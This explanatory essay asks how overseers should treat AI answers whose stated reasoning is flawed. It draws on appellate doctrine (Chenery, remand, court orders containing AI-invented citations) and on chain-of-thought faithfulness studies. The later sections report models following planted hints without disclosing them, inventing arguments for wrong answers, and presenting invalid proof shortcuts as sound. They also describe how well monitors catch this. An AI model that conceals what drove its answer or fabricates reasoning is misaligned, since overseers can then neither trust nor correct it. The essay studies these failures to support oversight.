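Some AI failures resemble the structural error in *Sullivan*. If the model was given another child's file, it produced no answer about this child, so it makes no sense to ask whether the mix-up influenced that answer. The right dose may still happen to be 300 mg, but the pharmacist would have to establish that from scratch.

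Overseers have a large advantage over courts because they can often rerun the same model with the faulty step changed. Judges cannot have the same jurors decide the case again as if they had never heard the confession.

The comparison is weaker on who may decide. Scalia objected in *Neder* that judges were making a decision that belonged to the jury. A model has no similar right to choose the dose, so a pharmacist who finds a better answer can use it. If the hospital's rules reserve the decision for someone else, the pharmacist has to send the case back to them.

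Legal rules have purposes besides accuracy. Courts sometimes exclude a gun that the police found in an illegal search, to deter such searches, even though the gun is good evidence. Field gives the example of discrimination in jury selection. A jury chosen without discrimination might have reached the same verdict, but the rule against it also protects the dignity of the people whom officials excluded. The rule would become an "empty exhortation" if courts always called such discrimination harmless and nobody enforced the rule in another way. Field therefore argues that breaking such a rule should lead to automatic reversal, because the violation would otherwise always count as harmless.

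An overseer concerned only with accuracy has no reason to do the same. Suppose the model found the child's correct weight in a file it had no permission to open. The hospital may have good reason to reject the answer, to keep anyone from relying on unauthorised access. But the breach does not make the weight less accurate, so the pharmacist should be just as confident that 300 mg is the right dose.

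## When may a reviewer supply a better reason, and when must the decision be made again?

An appeal court that finds a bad reason in a decision can sometimes replace it with a better one and let the outcome stand. In other cases it must remand the decision, which means sending it back to whoever made it to decide again. In American law, the choice depends on who has the power to make the judgement that the bad reason was supposed to support.

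### Courts, agencies and the *Chenery* rule

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). To reorganise, a holding company for water, gas and electricity businesses needed approval from the SEC, the federal agency that regulates securities markets. While the SEC was considering a series of plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares. Under the final plan, these would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock.

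The SEC accepted that the managers had bought the shares openly and at a fair price. It still refused to let them profit, and made them surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It reasoned that managers hold a position of trust, and that courts had already established that people in such a position may not trade in this way.

The Supreme Court read the cases that the SEC relied on and found no such principle in them. The SEC also told the Court that managers have so much control over a reorganisation that a strict ban makes sense even when nobody has cheated, and that it had studied enough reorganisations to know this. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground, because the SEC had not relied on it when making the order.

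If a lower court had made the same kind of mistake, an appeal court could have upheld its decision. Appeal courts affirm a lower court's correct result even when the lower court gave the wrong reason for it. The Supreme Court thought the justification for this was obvious, since it would be wasteful to send a case back for the lower court to announce the same result when the appeal court can state the right legal ground itself.

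That justification does not apply when the appeal court has no power to supply the better reason. If the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and no jury has found it, the appeal judges cannot find it themselves. The Court applied the same principle to the SEC. Congress had asked the agency to decide whether a reorganisation was "fair and equitable", and had left it free to set stricter standards than judges would. The SEC could have chosen a stricter standard for managers who trade during a reorganisation, but it expressly said it was only following the courts. If judges had upheld the order on a stricter standard, they would have made that choice for the SEC.

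The rule therefore depends mainly on who is entitled to decide the question. Competence matters indirectly, since one reason to give a question to a specialised agency is that its staff know the subject. But the person who knows more isn't always the one entitled to decide. A judge who knew more about utility finance than the commissioners would still have had to send the order back, and an appeal judge with a poor grasp of accounting may replace a trial judge's legal reasoning in a tax case.

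### The same result on new reasons

When the case returned to the SEC, the reorganised company asked it to treat the managers' shares like everyone else's. The SEC refused again in 1945, this time because of the managers' powers rather than court precedents. It explained that the managers controlled the accounts and dividend policies of the whole group, drew up the reorganisation plan and could amend it whenever they liked. Managers who were also buying shares would be tempted to use these powers to keep the price low, and investors could lose money even if nobody meant them harm.

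A lower court thought that the 1943 decision ruled this out, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in 1947 and upheld the new order. In the Court's view, its earlier decision had rejected only the SEC's first reason and had left open whether the managers should keep their profit. Thinking that the SEC's mistake gave the managers a "vested right" to win would be a legal version of the argument from fallacy, and the Court held that they had no such right.

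So the managers lost twice, with four years between the two Supreme Court decisions. But after the remand, the body Congress had chosen made the decision under the standard Congress had set. The reasons the SEC gave in 1945 also let managers of similar companies plan around its objections or challenge them. In 1947 the Court stressed that an agency must state its grounds clearly, because judges should not have to guess at the theory behind a decision before they can review it.

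It is harder to tell whether anyone at the SEC reconsidered the result. The reasons it gave in 1945 closely resemble the argument it had made to the Supreme Court two years earlier in defence of its first order. The commissioners may have believed this all along and explained themselves badly, or they may have wanted to keep the outcome and adopted the best available defence of it. The Court said the SEC was bound to deal with the problem "afresh", but it reviewed only whether the new reasons were lawful and supported by evidence, and a good rationalisation would pass that test as easily as real reconsideration.

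Rationalisation was easy in this case because the same agency decided both times, it had defended its earlier answer in public, and a standard like "fair and equitable" leaves room for either result. If an agency would confirm 90% of its sound decisions after a remand and 80% of its unsound ones, its confirmation should raise an observer's confidence in the decision only from 50% to 53%. Rationalisation is harder when the answer can be checked. A pharmacist who redoes a dose calculation and shows every line will find it difficult to reach 300 mg again if the right figure is 400 mg.

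### When a remand would be pointless

In his 1969 article *Chenery Revisited*, federal appeals judge Henry Friendly argued that a court need not send a decision back every time it finds a flaw in an agency's reasons. It should do so when there is a significant chance that the agency would have decided differently without the error.

This is compatible with the *Chenery* rule because the court is predicting what the agency would do and leaves the decision to the agency. Sometimes the prediction is easy. Suppose an agency refuses someone a pilot's licence because he failed the eye test and because he is too young, and either ground is enough under its rules. If the eye test turns out to belong to another applicant, the agency will still refuse the licence. But if the agency had weighed his eyesight, his flying record and his instructors' opinions together, nobody outside the agency could be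 sure how it would weigh the rest without the eye test.

By this standard the 1943 remand was not pointless, even though the SEC reached the same result again. Whether a remand is worthwhile depends on what the court knows when it orders one, and in 1943 the court knew that the SEC's only stated ground had failed and that the SEC could still decide either way.

The weakness of Friendly's test is that judges may predict that the agency would do whatever they themselves think right. Judges can make the same mistake under harmless-error rules when they predict what a jury would have done, and the exonerations in the previous section are a reason to doubt how well they avoid it. Predictions about an agency are safest where its own rules determine the answer, as with the applicant who is too young.

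An overseer can apply the test to a model's answer. If the model recommended one of three treatments after weighing side effects, cost and convenience, but got the side effects wrong, there is a real chance that a correct comparison would favour another treatment.

### Court orders that rely on invented cases

Lawyers who use AI tools for research have filed documents citing court decisions that do not exist. American trial judges often sign orders drafted by one side's lawyer, so some of these invented decisions have ended up in court orders. Appeal courts then have to review a result that may still be right even though the reasons given for it are partly fictional.

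The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reported an early example from a Georgia divorce, *Shahid v. Esaam*. The trial court had rejected the wife's petition in an order that cited two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently written the order. The wife argued that the citations made it void on its face. The husband's brief did not answer this argument, and cited 11 more cases that were either invented or irrelevant. The Georgia Court of Appeals reversed because the fake citations prevented it from reviewing the order properly.

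The Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) involved much higher stakes. Payne was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, and had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI software to draft the state's briefs opposing her request and a proposed order denying it, and did not check the citations. The trial judge signed the order. The Georgia Supreme Court listed nine citations in the order that either did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. The prosecutor then identified 12 more bad citations in the state's briefs to the trial court.

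According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026), Georgia's chief justice said shortly before the hearing that fake citations do little harm as long as judges read the cases lawyers cite. That safeguard evidently failed in Payne's case.

In May 2026 the court vacated (cancelled) the order and told the trial court to write a new one. The justices barred the lawyers for both sides from drafting the replacement and suspended the prosecutor from practising before their court for six months. They did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial, and her conviction stayed in place in the meantime.

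The ban on drafting by counsel deals with a problem that removing the fake cases would not have solved. A prosecutor had assembled the order's reasons with an AI tool, so the order was poor evidence of why the judge had denied the request or how closely the judge had considered it. If the prosecutor had replaced the fake citations with real ones, the order would have defended the same outcome better. When the trial court writes a new order itself, someone without a stake in the case at least has to work through the arguments, although the judge still knows the first outcome.

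The California Court of Appeal reached a different result two months earlier in *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026). Joan Torres wanted shared custody of Kyra, a dog that his former partner, Leslie Munoz, had kept after they separated. The family court refused. Its order cited two cases for the idea that courts must consider the well-being and stability of the people involved. Neither case was real as cited, and one came from a Reddit article by a blogger who writes about divorce. Munoz's lawyer had introduced the cases, but Torres's lawyer had drafted the order at the court's request and copied them into it.

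The appeal judges had "no difficulty" finding that the family court had abused its discretion by relying on fictional cases. They added that the result might still have been right, since the factors the court considered could be proper ones and it might have reached the same decision under genuine law. But they were concerned that the invented cases could have affected how much weight the court gave those factors, which is close to Friendly's reason for a remand.

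The appeals court nevertheless affirmed the order, because Torres had forfeited the objection. A party generally can't complain on appeal about a mistake they could have pointed out at the time, and Torres's own lawyer had written this one into the order. Munoz kept the dog, and the court fined her lawyer $5,000 for continuing to insist that the cases were real. The decision to affirm is no evidence that the family court was right about Kyra. Like the plain-error rule, forfeiture exists to make lawyers object early. An overseer has no similar reason to trust an answer just because nobody objected when the model first gave it.

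The Georgia Court of Appeals took a third course in June 2026, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. It overturned the trial court's order and ruled that the school district was immune from some of the claims, which arose from three groups of race discrimination allegations by Black former principals (Elletson, 2026, *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*). The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the order, and the appeals court listed the order's faults, including misquotations, at least one invented case and a failure to follow binding Georgia precedent (Berman, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*).

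Here the appeal court answered the question itself. Whether the law makes a school district immune is a legal question that an appeal court can decide without deferring to the trial judge. The order also contained legal errors unrelated to the invented case, so the court would have had grounds to overturn it even if every citation had been real.

### Should an invented case void the decision automatically?

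In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, proposes a simpler approach for California. Courts would reverse any decision that rests on fabricated authority, without asking whether the fabrication made a difference. "Tipsy coachman" is a nickname for the rule that a right result can survive a wrong reason, taken from an Oliver Goldsmith poem in which a drunk coachman still gets the carriage home. Mixon objects that a reviewer can't judge the reasoning behind a decision without legal authority they can trust.

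The proposal has some merit when the decision was discretionary. The appeal judges in the dog case could not tell how much the invented cases had influenced the family court, and they had no transcript of the hearing. Once the fake authorities are removed from an order like that, a reviewer has very little left to assess. Automatic reversal would also give judges a strong reason to look up every case before they sign an order. *Payne* already comes close to the proposal in practice, since the Georgia justices vacated the order because of its citations and did not discuss whether those citations had affected the outcome.

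But the argument is much weaker for questions of law. If a tenant wins a case that the law clearly required her to win, but the judge's order cites an invented precedent, the appeal court can read the real precedents and affirm. Sending the case back would take months and end in the same ruling, which is the waste the Supreme Court described in 1943. The tenant may have had nothing to do with the fake citation. Penalties for the lawyer who supplied it, like those in *Payne* and the California case, discourage fake citations without punishing her.

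An automatic rule would also need a definition of fabrication. The obvious definition covers only invented cases, but a real case cited for something it doesn't say misleads a judge just as much, and the order in *Payne* contained both. Yet if every badly misdescribed case required a reversal, courts would again be reversing for technical errors.

Courts could drop the question of harm but keep the forfeiture rule, which would reduce the risk that lawyers plant a fake case, or notice one and keep quiet, as insurance against losing. With that rule in place, Torres would have lost under Mixon's proposal too.

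The *Chenery* contrast suggests what is probably the better rule. If the appeal court has the power to decide the question, it should do so and correct the reasons. If the decision called for someone else's judgement, and invented authority may have influenced that judgement, the court should send the decision back.

Whether the person who cited the invented case did anything wrong is a separate question. *Is it OK if “Actual Authorities” Support the “Bogus” Proposition Set Out* (Berman, 2026) describes a Mississippi lawyer who was threatened with sanctions over invented cases and at first answered that her legal propositions were correct. If they were, the court would have a reason to rule for her client, but she would still have told a judge that decisions existed when they did not.

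### Keeping an AI's answer for a different reason

For an overseer of an AI model, the rule depends mainly on competence. An overseer who can judge the question may keep the answer for their own reasons. Otherwise, the overseer has only the model's stated reasons and needs a fresh derivation if those reasons fail.

Suppose the model supports its 300 mg dose for a child by citing a national guideline of 15 mg per kilogram, and the guideline turns out not to exist. A pharmacist can look up the hospital's real guideline, find that it gives the same figure, and calculate 300 mg from the child's weight. The dose can then stay, and the pharmacist should be as confident in it as in any other dose they calculate. A ward clerk can also discover that the guideline doesn't exist, but can't tell whether 15 mg per kilogram is sensible. The clerk should ask someone who can work out the dose rather than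 look for a more convincing citation.

Many overseers can judge some steps of an argument but not others. An accountant who reviews a model's estimate of the damages in a lawsuit may be able to correct the interest calculation but not to say whether the defendant is liable. After the correction, the total may again follow from the argument. But the accountant still accepts some steps on the model's word, and the interest error is some reason to trust those steps less. Someone who can judge liability should review them.

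An overseer might also want to ask the model for a better reason. That new reason would resemble the second argument the SEC offered the Supreme Court for its first order. Courts refuse such arguments, good or bad, because of who is entitled to decide. An overseer who only wants to know whether the answer is right need not be so strict. If the pharmacist checks the model's new calculation and finds it correct, the calculation supports the dose, no matter when or why the model produced it.

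The clerk gains much less from a new argument. A model asked to defend 300 mg will probably produce a defence whether or not the figure is right, and the clerk cannot tell a good defence from a bad one. Asking the model to justify itself is therefore least useful to the overseers who need the most help. The clerk would gain more from having someone who has not seen the first answer work through the question from the start than from another argument for the same answer.

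A reviewer who keeps an answer for a new reason should replace the old reason with the new one in the record. In the dog case, Munoz's lawyer told the appeal court that she had assumed the citations were sound because they were already in the lower court's official record. The Daily Journal's *Citation Laundering* is named for the way fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. A hospital's records could give the invented guideline legitimacy in the same way. If the pharmacist approves the dose but leaves the citation in the child's file, the next doctor or AI model to read the file may assume a pharmacist has checked the citation, and may use it for another child whose dose nobody works out independently.

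## What follows for the answer when the stated reasoning is not the real reasoning?

A pharmacist who replaces an invented guideline with a real one has repaired the argument for a dose. Sometimes the argument is already sound, but the model did not use it to reach its answer. In one cell of the first section's table, for example, the model wrote out a correct calculation of 300 mg but had copied the figure from an old note.

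If the stated reasoning was not the real reasoning, a pharmacist who has checked the calculation can ignore the discrepancy. But an overseer who trusted the answer only because the model seemed to have worked it out carefully no longer has that reason to trust it, and needs to know what produced it.

### Hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

Most of the evidence comes from cue experiments. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards another option. When the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged a prompt so that the right option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B even when B was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their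 explanations never mentioned the pattern.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later ran similar tests on reasoning models. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so the models were not omitting it to save space.

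Tests on other models have given higher figures. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hints in 70% of those cases. The rate varied by hint and by model, from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

| What the hint tells the model | Share of cases acknowledged |
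|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages come from an AI judge that counted a hint as acknowledged only if the written reasoning depended on it. A looser method, which began with a keyword search, gave 83% overall and 97% for the professor hint. An overseer who reads only the final response will see far fewer acknowledgements. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of their final responses.

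Anthropic reported that the test no longer worked on some of its newer models because they hardly used the hints. But Redwood Research's *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) found that all thirty models tested, including ten Claude models, still followed hints. The newest GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the wrong hints they followed, although the judge had only a summary of their reasoning. Redwood could not reproduce the 39% figure for DeepSeek R1. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the rate at which R1 mentioned hints was much higher. With the older Claude 3 Opus judging the same traces, it was close to the original figure. Some of the low rates from 2025 may therefore reflect the judge as well as the model.

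### An answer taken from a hint is about as reliable as the hint

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a training exercise in which models solved arithmetic problems that came with a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. A model that copied the guess would be right equally often, however good its written arithmetic was. Copying would therefore lower the accuracy of a model that solves 95% of such problems unaided and raise the accuracy of one that solves 40%. An overseer who learns that a model copied the guess should judge the answer's reliability by the professor's record rather than the model's record at arithmetic.

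The model may also be selective about which hints it follows. Redwood found that models followed right hints more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model adopts 60% of the professor's right guesses and 20% of the wrong ones. If 75 out of 100 guesses are right, it will adopt 45 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so 90% of the answers it takes from the professor will be right.

When a model follows a hint without mentioning it, the omission can be slight evidence that the answer is right. All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint they had followed if it was wrong than if it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 points after Redwood dropped the questions that a model sometimes got right without the hint. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Cornish and Rogers, found a larger gap on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged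 a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but acknowledged fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

Suppose a model has followed a hint that had a 50% chance of being right, and that it acknowledges 70% of the wrong hints it follows and 51% of the right ones. If it doesn't acknowledge this one, the chance that its answer is right rises from 50% to 62% (49 ÷ (49 + 30)). An overseer can use this calculation only if they already know that the model followed a hint, because otherwise the lack of acknowledgment might mean that there was no hint.

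### Difficult questions and difficult hints

Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Similarly, *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reported that unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where the model's own belief was weak. This is a problem for overseers, who are most likely to depend on the written reasoning when a question is hard.

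A hint that is hard to use has the opposite effect. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could usually answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer. A complex one gave a rule, such as a sum to work out, that led to a wrong answer. With simple hints, GPT-5.5 chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option with no hint. With complex hints, the difference was only 5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it disclosed nearly all of those it followed.

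One explanation is the limit described in the first section, that a model has to write down intermediate results to carry out a long calculation. But a model may also be less willing to act on a hint once it has to reason about it openly, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The limit isn't the full explanation, because models usually wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have decoded it silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing it out a habit, in which case different training could remove the habit.

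A pharmacist can apply the distinction to the old note. If the note gives a dose of 300 mg, the model can copy it without comment, so a trace that doesn't mention the note is little evidence that the model ignored it. If the note gives a dose for a different weight, a model that used it would have to rescale the dose, and the trace would probably show the rescaling.

### The effect of training

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than other models do. But more of the same training may not help much. When Anthropic trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the final answer, the rate of mentions rose at first and then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

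Size explains very little. In Young's tests, two models with 32 billion parameters each acknowledged hints 56% and 81% of the time.

The developers of OLMo-3 have published versions of the model from successive stages of its training, which let Dhoot and colleagues track how the behaviour developed. After learning to imitate worked examples, the model followed wrong hints more than at any other stage, but it was also most open about doing so. It often derived the right answer, noticed the conflict with the hint and wrote that it was giving in. The next stage trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. It then followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to build an argument that ended at the hinted answer and present the result as its own. Reinforcement learning made it follow hints even less often but did not restore its openness. In this one family of models, later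 training made the model less likely to follow wrong hints, but it also made the remaining cases harder to detect.

### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Critics can object to studies that plant hints, because ordinary questions don't contain them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) used none in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where exactly one answer should be yes, and collected ten answers to each question from 15 models.

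They flagged a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model's answers to similar questions also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points, and the right answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of flagged pairs, at 13.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning had the lowest, at 0.04% (two pairs). Early drafts of the paper gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

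In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, saying that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no again, saying that comparing places on different continents makes little geographic sense.

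If an overseer asks both questions and the model answers no to each, exactly one answer is right. Without further information, each has a 50% chance of being correct, however confident its argument sounds. An overseer who can judge the arguments may do better, since the one about hemispheres is sound and the one about continents is not. In about half of a typical model's flagged pairs, the model kept its line of argument but changed its facts, for instance by giving a film two release dates, and an overseer can look up the correct date.

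An overseer who asks only one of the questions can have much more confidence in an answer that goes against the model's usual lean than in one that follows it. Over 200 attempts at each question, Gemini answered no 198 times when no was right and 126 times when it was wrong. If the overseer is equally likely to ask either question, a no is therefore right 61% of the time (198 ÷ 324). If all the other answers were yes, a yes is right 97% of the time (74 ÷ 76).

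Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the contradictions as rationalisation, in which the model settles on yes or no and then argues for it. They acknowledge that rewording a question might instead change which facts the model recalls. But in a median of 18% of flagged pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only the argument. They also found that before the reasoning begins, the model's internal state partly encodes which answer it leans toward. One of the two answers is wrong under either explanation, so the cause doesn't change the odds that a given answer is right.

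More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of flagged pairs rose slightly when its token limit was raised from 1,024 to 64,000. On some questions, the model declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit but invented reasons for a yes or a no under the higher one.

### Right answers with unsound proofs

The same paper looks at 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that:

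2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. It then tried one combination for n = 2, which failed, and claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger n. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the paper calls the reasoning an unfaithful illogical shortcut, meaning a plainly invalid step that the model presents as sound. When given the same step in a new chat, the model classified it as invalid.

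The proof is useless to anyone who needed one, but someone who needed only the answer has to work out how the model got it. The model may have remembered the answer from its training data, in which case the answer is as reliable as that memory. But Arcuschin and colleagues also found such shortcuts on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended, so memory cannot explain all of them. The model may instead have guessed from the first case or two. Such guesses are probably right more often on competition problems, which tend to have neat answers, than on questions from an engineering project.

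The study can't show how often shortcuts lead to wrong answers because the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers. Ren and colleagues, whose figures appear in the second section, also examined wrong answers and found that a shortcut's effect on accuracy depended on the model.

### Is leaving something out the same as misreporting?

Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence of this kind that written reasoning is not an explanation of the model's answer. They say an explanation must disclose all the relevant causes, and the conclusion must depend on the reasons given. They found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 medical papers. In one of their examples, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a road sign, and the written reasoning is that there are no obstacles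 ahead. Engineers who believe the text will look for the fault in the wrong place.

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), nostalgebraist objects that these experiments set a standard people don't meet either. Human decisions also depend on many factors, and nobody expects an explanation to list them all. Researchers also seldom know what the model actually did, so they can't compare the trace with it. They can only test whether something outside the trace affected the answer, and finding that it did doesn't show that the trace is false.

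*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested this objection. If a trace omits a hint only because it is a compressed account, other attempts at the same question should sometimes include it. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many responses and counted how often at least one of 16 mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the figure was close to 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. With hints hidden in data or in visual markers, extra attempts hardly raised the figure for any of the three.

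They also took traces that the model had written with a hint but that did not mention it, and attached them to the question without the hint. The traces still made the hinted answer more likely, so the written argument had carried some of the hint's influence. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, asked models for an answer after each step and also found that whether reasoning mentioned the hint was separate from whether it influenced the answer. In some models, reasoning that never mentioned the hint steadily raised confidence in the hinted answer. In others, the reasoning acknowledged the hint, but the model's confidence was already high before the first step and barely changed.

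METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) adds that a model can use a simple clue without writing anything down, so its reasoning need not mention the clue. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. In 21,272 runs where a model had to reason in writing to decipher the clue, METR found only three in which it may have hidden both the clue and the deciphering. An AI detector that could not see the clue identified 99% of the runs that relied on one and wrongly flagged about 4% of the honest solutions. Even very simple clues left signs, because a model that could not solve the problem had no real solution to write down.

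These replies work well against the claim that traces are useless, but less well where models misreport their reasoning. Anthropic trained models on tasks that rewarded a wrong hinted answer, and the models took the hint over 99% of the time. In most of these tasks, they admitted it in under 2% of cases, and they often invented arguments for why the wrong answer was right. Inventing an argument is misreporting rather than omission, and so is giving the same film two different release dates.

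When an overseer is judging a single answer, an omission can be a harder problem than an invented fact, because a reader can check an invented fact and find it false. The dose copied from the old note came with a flawless calculation, so checking the stated reasoning would have found no error. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using traces to discount unreliable answers but not to certify good ones.

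### Unfaithfulness has no fixed effect on accuracy

When METR and Young designed their hints, they determined whether the answers that models silently took from them would be right. METR's clues were correct, so those answers were all right, while Young's hints always pointed to a wrong option, so those answers were all wrong. The number of contradictory pairs a model produces is also not closely related to its overall accuracy. On Arcuschin and colleagues' questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had similar accuracy to the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet but about four times as many flagged pairs.

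A model can also give a false account of a method that works. Barez and colleagues cite research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combines a rough estimate of the total with something like a memorised table, but when asked how it got the answer, it describes the method children learn at school. The reason to trust the sum is the model's record on sums of this size, not its description of the method.

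Knowing that the stated reasoning is unfaithful doesn't by itself tell an overseer how much to change their confidence in the answer. They also need to know what produced the answer and how often that source is right. If they can't find out, they have to rely on the model's accuracy on similar questions, which already reflects the hints and shortcuts it usually uses. That record can mislead when circumstances change. For example, a model that copies doses from earlier notes will look accurate in a hospital where most notes are a few weeks old, but it will give too low a dose to a growing child whose last note is two years old.

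## How can an overseer test whether the answer depended on the faulty step?

An overseer who can run the model again can change one step in the trace, have the model continue from there, and see whether it still gives the same answer. They then don't have to rely only on the model's general record. This test edits the reasoning, unlike cue experiments, which add something to the question. If changing the step changes the answer, the model causally used that step.

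### Changing one step

Lanham and colleagues first ran this experiment in 2023, on a model with 175 billion parameters. One question said that 30% of the people in an invented country own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asked what share of the population has at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then replaced one sentence of its reasoning with a mistaken version that gave 20% instead of 24%. Continuing from there, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its original answer had depended on that sentence.

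They also cut the model's reasoning short and asked for an answer immediately. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, while reasoning raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%.

Jia and Mu ran a similar experiment on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They took 7,691 questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, and changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. In school arithmetic questions, they changed a number or an operation. In the other questions, they inserted verbal errors, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right option or reversing a conclusion. They then had the model continue from the changed step,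 and sorted the 21,238 continuations by whether the model ignored the change, corrected it openly or followed it to a wrong answer.

| Test | Accuracy before any change | Ignored | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (hard reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

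The split between "ignored" and "corrected" is unreliable. Among continuations that did not follow the error, the share labelled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how Jia and Mu worded the instructions to their AI judge. The "followed" column is more reliable because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong, but the automatic scoring marked some right answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a random sample that two people checked by hand, the model followed the error in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The order is the same as in the automatic scores, but the gap between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU is smaller.

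### Difficulty and training

These tests differ in more than difficulty, because Jia and Mu had changed numbers only in the school arithmetic. They therefore tried each kind of change on both easy and hard arithmetic:

| | School arithmetic | Multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed number or operation** | 3.9% followed | 64.5% followed |
| **Verbal error** | 6.5% followed | 18.6% followed |

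For the same kind of numerical change, the model followed the error about 16 times as often on the hard problems. Jia and Mu then fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the statistical model could explain, and the kind of change accounted for 0.8%.

To test whether the answer depended on a calculation, an overseer has to change a figure that the later steps would use. On the hard arithmetic, the model followed changed numbers more than three times as often as it followed verbal errors, so an overseer should not conclude from the 0.8% that any edit is an adequate test.

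The clearest evidence that difficulty matters comes from within MMLU, where the question format and the kinds of change stayed the same. The model followed the error in 7.5% of high-school psychology cases and 53.7% of global facts cases. This rate depends on how hard the question is for the particular model. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests and followed errors more often on each, at 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%.

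Training can offset this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason at length, was less accurate than Gemma on every test but followed errors in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases. Jia and Mu attribute these low rates to the model's habit of checking its own work. But they edited the solution the model wrote after its thinking phase, so these results do not show that it ignored its thinking.

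Gemma also followed early errors more often (33.5%) than late ones (22.5%), partly because an early error can affect more later steps. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that accuracy dropped substantially when the first step was wrong.

### Copying the last line

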